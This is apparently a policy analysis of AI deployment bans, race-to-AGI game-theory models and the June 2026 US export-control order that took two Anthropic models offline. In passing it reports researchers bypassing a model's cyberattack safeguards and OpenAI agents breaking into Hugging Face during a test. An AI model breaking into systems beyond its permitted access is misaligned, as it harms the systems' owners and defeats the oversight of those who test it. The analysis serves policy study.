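Friedman (1981) contrasts penalties based on the victim's loss with penalties based on the offender's gain. If the fine equals the harm divided by *p*, a company still profits from deploying whenever its gain exceeds the harm to others. A ban is meant to prevent deployment even then, so the fine has to exceed *G*/*p*, which is $3 billion in the example above.

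### Why a stop order differs from a fine

A stop order cuts off a company's earnings from a product, while a fine only subtracts from them. If a product would earn *g* dollars a day for *T* days and officials take it offline after *t* days, the company earns *gt* instead of *gT*. If the order comes on the first day, the company earns nothing and has still paid its development costs. Officials don't need to estimate the company's profits for a stop order to work, because a large company automatically loses more than a small one.

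Becker similarly argues that replacing fines with imprisonment reduces crime partly because people cannot commit most offences from a cell. But a company has to carry out a stop order itself, so the order still needs a penalty larger than the daily gain from defiance. Defiance is easy to detect because anyone can check whether a public service is still running, so *p* is close to 1.

Under the version of the Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives, the attorney general could also sue for a court order, so a company could not simply pay the daily fine and continue. The fine could be well below the maximum, because officials could impose it only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and they would have to consider the company's good faith and past record.

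A mistaken stop order does more harm to society than a mistaken fine. A fine moves money from the company to the government, so Becker puts its net social cost at about zero, apart from the expense of collecting it. A mistaken stop order deprives customers of something useful, and nobody receives what they lose.

### What the proposed fines amount to

The table compares daily sales with the maximum daily fines in the Kill Switch Act ($2 million, or $20 million for defying an emergency order) and the FRONTIER Act ($10 million). The sales figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are their latest run rates.

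| Company | Sales per day | $2 million fine | $10 million fine | $20 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the Kill Switch Act's floor, $500 million a year | $1.4 million | 146% | 730% | 1,460% |
| OpenAI, $50 billion | $137 million | 1.5% | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Anthropic, $81 billion | $222 million | 0.9% | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Even the smaller fine would wipe out the sales of a company that only just falls under the Act, but the largest developers take in that much in about 15 minutes. A fixed fine deters less as a company grows, whereas the European Union's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is about 11 days' sales for a company of any size. It is somewhat less for a fast-growing company because it is based on the previous year's turnover.

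Profit is closer than revenue to what a company gains by defying an order. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, profit is about $33 million a day, and a $20 million fine would take 60% of that. But profit understates the gain, because the company would still owe most of its computing bill with the model switched off, so the true figure lies between profit and revenue.

Whether the fine is large enough also depends on what customers do. Suppose the suspended model brings in 40% of Anthropic's sales and three-quarters of that business moves to one of the company's older models. Anthropic then loses 10% of its sales, about $22 million a day, which is slightly more than the $20 million fine for defiance. That fine might be enough to enforce an order against one model with a good substitute, but it would be far too small to enforce an order against everything the company sells.

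Being first may be worth much more than the sales lost during a suspension. Investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, mostly for profits it has yet to make. If an early release raised its chance of earning those profits by one percentage point, the release would be worth about $15 billion, equal to 750 days of the maximum fine. Becker's inequality still applies, but *G* depends on what rivals do, so estimating it requires a different kind of model.

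### Racing to build first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

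Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at

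*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity among the five brings it down to 60%.

These formulas suggest that banning some teams reduces the risk only slightly if several others remain. Removing one team of five lowers the risk from 80% to 75%, while removing one of two lowers it to zero because the remaining team has no competitors. A state monopoly would therefore be very safe in this model, provided that no other team existed anywhere. A legal minimum for *s* could reduce the risk as much without removing any teams. It would lower every team's score by the same amount, so no team would fall behind by complying.

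If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Disclosure laws could therefore do harm if they reveal how far each company has got, although this result doesn't apply to disclosing safety measures. The result also depends on the model's settings. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own.

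### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds the size of the disaster and reaches a bleaker result. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all the cognitive work that people do. The one who deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *q* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − *q* it is unsafe and each player loses *D*. The expected payoffs are:

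Leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

A player prefers to lead once the first expression exceeds the second. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*D*, appears in both and cancels out, so the players start to race when *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*), however large the catastrophe would be. But leading has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*q*). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss.

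Suppose that deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player $200 billion, and the follower gets nothing. Each player races to deploy once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion, although deploying is worthwhile only above $62.5 billion. If the catastrophe would cost each player $400 billion, the threshold for deployment to be worthwhile rises to $112.5 billion, but the threshold for racing stays at $12.5 billion.

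The cancellation assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys with the same chance of disaster. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting preserves the peace and a larger potential catastrophe does deter. A ban that bound both players would make the race more like the standoff, because the alternative to deploying would be that nobody deploys. *D* would then affect the decision again. A ban on only one player would leave the other free to take the lead, and the restrained player would still bear the risk. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that starts before the race. In it, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues unintended goals) exceeds the advantage of moving first.

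Tan's result gets worse if players trust themselves more than each other. A company that thinks its own system has a 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance sees an extra benefit in leading, equal to the ten-point difference multiplied by *D*. In the example this is $20 billion, twice the cost of deployment, so the company would deploy even without a prize. The most worried company may then be the hardest to deter, especially if it overrates its own caution.

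Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The Hugging Face breach is a small test of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for a while and then resumed. The model would not have predicted the slowdown.

### Liability, collateral and a shared prize

Tan's first remedy is a liability that only the deploying company pays, not the follower, so it does not cancel out. The company would post collateral, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The collateral has to be posted in advance because no court would be left to collect it after an existential catastrophe. Tan calculates that collateral of 2*D* would delay deployment until it benefited the two players jointly, since each stands to lose *D*.

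In the example, that would be $400 billion. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe and treats the result as a direction to move in rather than an amount to reach. Smaller sums still help. For example, $50 billion would raise the racing threshold from $12.5 billion to $25 billion.

Tan's formula may overstate how much collateral is needed. In the formula, the company loses its collateral only if the system proves unsafe, which has a one-in-five chance in the example. But in Tan's description, the company forfeits the collateral if it deploys without a certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A guaranteed loss deters five times as strongly as a one-in-five chance of the same loss, so $80 billion would deter as much as $400 billion does in the formula. The scheme would then depend heavily on the certifier, because a company with a certificate would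 not risk its collateral.

Ordinary liability, in which victims sue after the harm, does not need a certifier, but it deters too little for the largest harms. If a company worth $1.5 trillion has a product with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, society's expected loss is $50 billion. The company's expected loss is at most $15 billion, because it cannot pay more than it owns, and it is lower still if victims might fail to prove their case. A large developer could pay in full for damage of a few billion dollars, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a real cost.

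The second remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" that redistributes the profits from AGI. If the follower is sure of a large enough share, it has less reason to hurry. In the example, the share would have to be 44%. A company's shareholders seem very unlikely to agree to that, but Tan thinks collateral alone may not be enough, since a company might accept losing it in order to dominate everyone else.

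A central variable in these models is how bad it is to lose, expressed as either enmity or the follower's share. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar variable, the size of the winner's advantage, in a game between a leading and a lagging country. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If a safe loser does almost as well as the winner, a country gains little by racing and takes a real risk.

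The AI market so far looks less winner-takes-all than Tan assumes. OpenAI launched its chatbot first, yet Anthropic now sells more, and customers switch in response to price cuts. An AI that can improve itself quickly might make the market winner-takes-all, and companies may act on that fear long before anyone knows whether it is justified.

### One company's restraint against a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much it matters whether a limit binds one developer or all of them. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial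 prize.

A lab will accept another month's delay if the month reduces the danger by enough. Under a common rule the labs count all the danger and nobody gains a lead, so the required reduction is only the discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing lab requires

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*w*

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and *w* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The first term is larger than *r* because each lab counts only its own part of the danger. The second is the value of overtaking rivals. With three labs the total is 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under the common rule.

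| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06%; rivals 35% | not given | 57% |
| All labs race but spend 25% on safety | 75% | not given | 54% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

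One lab's restraint has about a quarter of the effect of the common rule. Labs respond to extra safety spending by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord. Its audits might reduce risk, but it doesn't limit speed, so each lab still gains as much from going faster.

The percentages in the table depend on assumptions that Gan does not claim to have measured. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research, so the model can't show that competition is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. When the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *κ*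 makes labs choose the assumed level of research.

Gan's rule also differs from a deployment ban because it limits research, leaves companies free to sell, and would even shift computing from research to customers. The model leaves revenue from services out of the labs' payoffs, so it cannot be used to predict how a ban on sales would affect the race. Such a ban might slow development by cutting the income that pays for research, but it could also speed development up by freeing computing for research that had been used to serve customers.

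In theory, publishing every research finding immediately would slow the labs as much as a common rule would, because no lab could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish. A national law is a common rule only for the companies it binds, so its value depends partly on how quickly foreign rivals catch up.

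*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two firms that continuously choose a speed between a full stop and the maximum, and describes two stable patterns, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races, while the leader runs ahead of the safety frontier by a chosen distance and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Firms that are level pause together unless they are already too far beyond what is safe. Faster safety research alone does not rule out racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. A government might therefore do some good just by getting both firms to expect restraint from each other.

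### Learning about harm over time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology whose dangers are not yet understood, whereas the race models cover who deploys first. Many sectors can switch to the new technology, which raises their productivity but may also cause harm through misuse. Society learns about the harm over time. Firms adopt too fast because they take the productivity gains but do not bear all the damage.

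*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that it is best to adopt a technology slowly at first, then faster if the news about its dangers is good. A technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption, because the possible damage grows with its productivity and using it before its dangers are clear puts more at stake. The published version adds the condition that the damage must be large.

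This supports delay rather than a permanent ban. It also supports treating sectors differently, because one rule for the whole economy is generally not enough to reach the best outcome. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the policy conclusion as a tax on machine learning plus restrictions in particular sectors. For example, a government might let agents write software but keep them out of power stations. Blocking a model everywhere would give up its benefits in sectors where mistakes do little harm.

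The case for waiting depends on how people learn about a technology's harms. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if regulators discover harms only by watching the technology in use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals them sooner. Gans also finds that liability after the fact works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios.

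Each account of learning probably holds for different harms. Regulators are likely to learn how often agents mishandle invoices by letting companies use them, and those mistakes are reversible. Some serious dangers show up without deployment, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone could buy the model. Learning by use is least attractive for catastrophes, because the first one could do more harm than all the delay, and no company could pay for the damage afterwards.

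### Unknown payoffs, hasty firms and hidden violations

Real companies do not know *V*, *D* or *q*, and they disagree about them, so precise results such as the 44% share cannot be used as policy targets. The first company to deploy is likely to be the one with the most optimistic estimate, so a fine large enough to deter an average company may not deter it. A stop order has less of this problem because officials can issue one without knowing how much profit the company expects. They still need some idea of the danger to avoid stopping the wrong products.

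The models also assume that companies pursue their interests consistently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the results. Company boards may behave differently from players in a simplified game, but the finding suggests that governments should watch the companies in second and third place as well as the leader. The Kill Switch Act's revenue test could miss a struggling challenger.

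Hidden violations weaken deterrence most. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the EU's maximum fine has an expected cost of about one day's sales. Hidden violations also weaken a shared rule because, as Gan points out, a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its odds. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, ignorance of capabilities makes teams more careful. But those teams have no agreement to keep, while a company that has promised to go slowly needs some assurance that its rivals are doing the same.

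Tan expects inspections to reduce the pressure to race in the early stages, when each side can see that the other is years from deploying. Near the end they could increase it, because a company that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Inspectors would also detect sales much more easily than internal use. A company cannot sell an agent to millions of customers in secret, but it could run one inside its own data centres for months before an outsider noticed.

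## The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off for every customer, because the US Commerce Department had forbidden it to let foreigners use them without a licence. The controls lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order was legally a licence requirement, not a ban, but it is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a government can take a frontier model out of use.

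### From release to return

Both products run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called someone in the administration about it on Thursday 11 June, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a policy podcast.

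An administration official told Mills that the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the models and failed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a similar account, saying that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Neither of Anthropic's main public statements on the order mentions such a request, so the claim that it refused rests on the officials' accounts.

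The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Simon Willison, a programmer, was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the model stopped answering at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) claims that Commerce gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to comply. If so, Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours, but the article misdates the release of Mythos 5 by two months and may also be wrong about the deadline. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

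Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June to negotiate, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable stayed offline. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Anthropic restored Fable to the public on 1 July, while Mythos returned at first only to a set of American organisations.

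### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes rules about which items need a licence. It can also privately tell one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that certain transactions now need one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters are fast because officials don't first have to write a rule for the whole industry.

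Lutnick's unusually broad letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, including foreigners living in the United States. Their inclusion relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's podcast that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

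Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address suggests a user's location but not their citizenship. Business customers made the problem harder, because many reach the model through other software. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company's internal tools or autonomous agents may send requests to a controlled model automatically, so a foreign employee could be using it without opening an Anthropic product. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Anthropic chose to cut off all users.

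The order did less to restrict internal use. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use the models, but the letter did not forbid its American employees from using them.

### What worried the government

Officials gave more than one reason for the order. Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The regulation required him to give this reason, and he did not set out the evidence for it. The official who spoke to Mills said, more practically, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

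There was also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that the claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

Each of these concerns would have needed a different remedy. Anthropic could repair a gap in its safeguards, and the government could gain time to protect its own computers. To keep out foreign intelligence services, Anthropic would have had to know much more about its users. Before the controls ended, Anthropic mainly worked on its safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and reported that this blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests from programmers doing ordinary work. The order therefore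 led to a change in the product, but the public record does not explain how that change addressed the concern about military intelligence.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

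Anthropic had tested this claim by the end of June. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, supported part of Anthropic's case, saying that such information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

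Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the test results are right, withdrawing Fable did very little to hinder attackers, since they could have used another model the same evening.

But officials could not have known all this on the Friday. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model behind a set of filters. The company also expected that someone would eventually find a method that defeated all the filters. An official who had just learned of one gap had some reason to stop the model before finding out how wide the gap was. That argument holds for a few days, but it became weaker with each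 week of testing. It would have been stronger if Commerce had treated comparable models the same way.

Anthropic's broader objection was that recalling models over any narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass attempt. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted Congress to create a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It later circulated a draft bill in Congress that would put the decision before a judge.

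It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score bypasses by severity. The score would depend on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could learn the technique. The scale would give officials a threshold for acting, although the companies they judge would have written it.

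### Is using a model an export?

It isn't obvious that anything is exported when someone in Canada uses a chatbot that runs on American servers, because the user receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the department's website. Members of Congress have also proposed a Remote Access Security Act to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests they don't think it already can.

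Lutnick relied on two provisions, one that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and another that covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The order required a licence for every foreigner, with citizens of friendly countries subject to the same terms as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying that provision to every foreigner.

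The best argument for Commerce is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If foreigners can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to look like transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. The comparison is persuasive but not decisive, because distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a program. Even so, the distillation argument better supports limits on suspicious bulk use than a rule that stops a Canadian from asking a single question.

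Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a particular answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) makes a similar argument, using the example of a safety test that draws out restricted information about weapons. This theory would justify controlling such answers, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves and did not identify which controlled items they helped to develop.

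Four members of the House, two from each party, raised many of these points with Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had followed the public-notice process in the export-control statute, and who would decide when to restore access. Three of the four, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, soon backed the bills on suspension orders that reached the House in July.

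No court has ruled on the order. Legion, a legal software company that employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls. Officials could rely on the same theory again, and Commerce could again end the shutdown before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

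### Free speech and pressure to cooperate

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that much of AI's development and use falls under the First Amendment, because people use AI to write, argue and learn. It fears that a president who can withdraw a model without publishing reasons could punish a company for making one he considers "too woke". Legion made the related argument in its lawsuit that a model and its answers are informational materials. American sanctions law exempts such materials, partly to protect the free exchange of ideas.

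Courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a model. *Petition and Appendix* (2026), a filing that asks the US Supreme Court to take up another case, describes an acknowledged split between appeal courts over when the First Amendment covers computer code. The government has won at least one comparable dispute, over design files that a company wanted to publish online. According to Midpage's summary, *Defense Distributed v. United States*, the court refused to block an export-control rule and found that the public interest favoured the government. Commerce could also argue that it restricted Fable because of what the model can do to computers, not because of any opinions it expresses. That is a good argument if the order really was about hacking, but without published evidence, nobody outside the government can check whether security was the real reason.

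Anthropic's history with the administration made people suspicious. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation". But Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models. Both rulings concern what the Pentagon buys, and neither establishes why Lutnick acted in June. They suggest that a company can get judges to examine the government's motives but cannot count on winning.

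Cato overstates its case in saying that a company cannot turn to the courts. Legion sued, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter within four days. Cato's complaint about "jawboning", the American term for officials using threats to get what they have no clear power to order, is harder to dismiss. In June the president had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Four weeks later Lutnick announced in a post, quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power. Some of this was not new, since the company had been cooperating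 on tests for nearly two years, but it made the promises while Commerce was deciding whether to let it sell its best product.

Keeping the bypass technique secret is justified because publishing it would teach it to attackers. That reason does not justify withholding the legal standard or the conditions for lifting the controls, since neither would help anyone attack a computer.

### What the shutdown cost

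Nobody appears to have published a figure for the sales Anthropic lost. The loss was probably modest for a company of its size. Fable had been on sale for only three days when it was taken offline, so few customers could have built much around it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Willison received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older model, instead, and Anthropic kept the business of customers who switched. The order does not seem to have deterred investors for long either. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* gives the company's valuation shortly before the order as $965 billion, and by its stock-market launch in November it was worth about $1.5 trillion. The rise does not rule out damage from the order, since much else happened in those five months, but it makes lasting damage on a large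 scale unlikely.

Some customers said they suffered more. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion describing its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". Plaintiffs who want an urgent court order have to claim irreparable harm, and a tool that had existed for three days seems unlikely to have become essential to a company's survival. A recall a year after release, when thousands of businesses had handed work to agents running on the model, would be far more disruptive.

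The order may have reduced trust in American companies abroad. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that a United States able to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm its own AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports his remark and adds that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. That figure is weak evidence of the order's effect, because use of Chinese models had been growing quickly since early 2025 and they are cheaper.

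The clearest effect on a competitor came on 26 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. OpenAI complied while Anthropic's public model was still offline under government orders, and called the limit a "short-term step" toward a broader release within weeks. However, the June executive order had already set up voluntary cooperation, so OpenAI might have agreed without Anthropic's example.

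### Does the threat deter?

Michael said on 19 October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He had just become a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, responsible for relations with AI developers. He cited past limits on exporting encryption as a precedent and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. If there were ever a real problem, he said, people could count on the president "to act with urgency".

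Companies have reason to believe him, because Commerce has done it once and faced few consequences. The threat may also be frightening because it is vague. *Anthropic Export Controls Stir Fear Of Unforeseen Sanctions* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a warning that technology companies could face unexpected sanctions, since the government has given the industry no guidance on what it counts as a national security risk. Without that guidance, a developer can't work out which safeguards would be enough, but it can reduce its risk by showing the model to officials early and doing what they ask. The threat therefore deters companies from releasing a model against the government's wishes, and how much this improves safety depends on how well officials judge which models are dangerous.

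The order could also discourage companies from reporting problems. Amazon's report led to the recall of a product that Amazon sells through its own cloud service. A developer that finds a similar gap in its own model might now prefer to fix it quietly. Anthropic has instead promised to notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and invited outside researchers to submit any they find, but a company that expected a shutdown in return might not do the same.

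*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the government had to back down because comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. That may be part of the reason, but the government had also obtained a new safeguard and a list of promises before the order ended. If Lutnick wanted those, he had no need to keep the order in place. The agreement covered only these two models, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

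The letter stopped deployment in less than five hours. But it was addressed to an American company that chose to obey, and a foreign developer could have ignored it. Evidence of deterrence would be a company holding back a finished model that it expected to profit from because it feared the Commerce Department. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 is the closest example, but the company expected a delay of only weeks.

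## How users and companies have responded to restrictions

Governments have restricted AI products several times since 2023. Companies with a local business to protect have generally stopped selling when a regulator told them to. Users have often looked for a way around the restrictions, especially where they faced no penalty themselves. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours, but one company's conduct over 18 days is limited evidence of how the industry responds to restrictions. The episode is also limited evidence of how customers respond, because they could switch to an older model.

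### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched it. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and the company itself cut off users in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after responding to the authority's concerns. Nobody threatened to punish Italians who kept using ChatGPT, so the block put legal pressure on OpenAI but only inconvenienced users.

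Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the block to test whether programmers got less done without ChatGPT. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and three countries without a block (Austria, France and Spain). They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the block with the same days in the week after it.

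The design, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy. Suppose the share of Italian programmers who publish code on a given day rises from 20% to 21%, while the share elsewhere rises from 20% to 23%. The estimated effect of the block is a fall of two percentage points, because Italy would presumably have gained three points without it. The method fails if Italian programmers would have behaved differently that week anyway. To check, Kreitmeir and Raschky pretended that the block had begun a week earlier, and then just before Easter 2022. They found no comparable effect in either case.

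On an average day, about 23% of the users produced some output. The block's estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the result is consistent with no effect or a small fall. However, Italians' daily chance of closing an "issue", an entry that records a bug or request, fell by about a third from a base of 1.4%.

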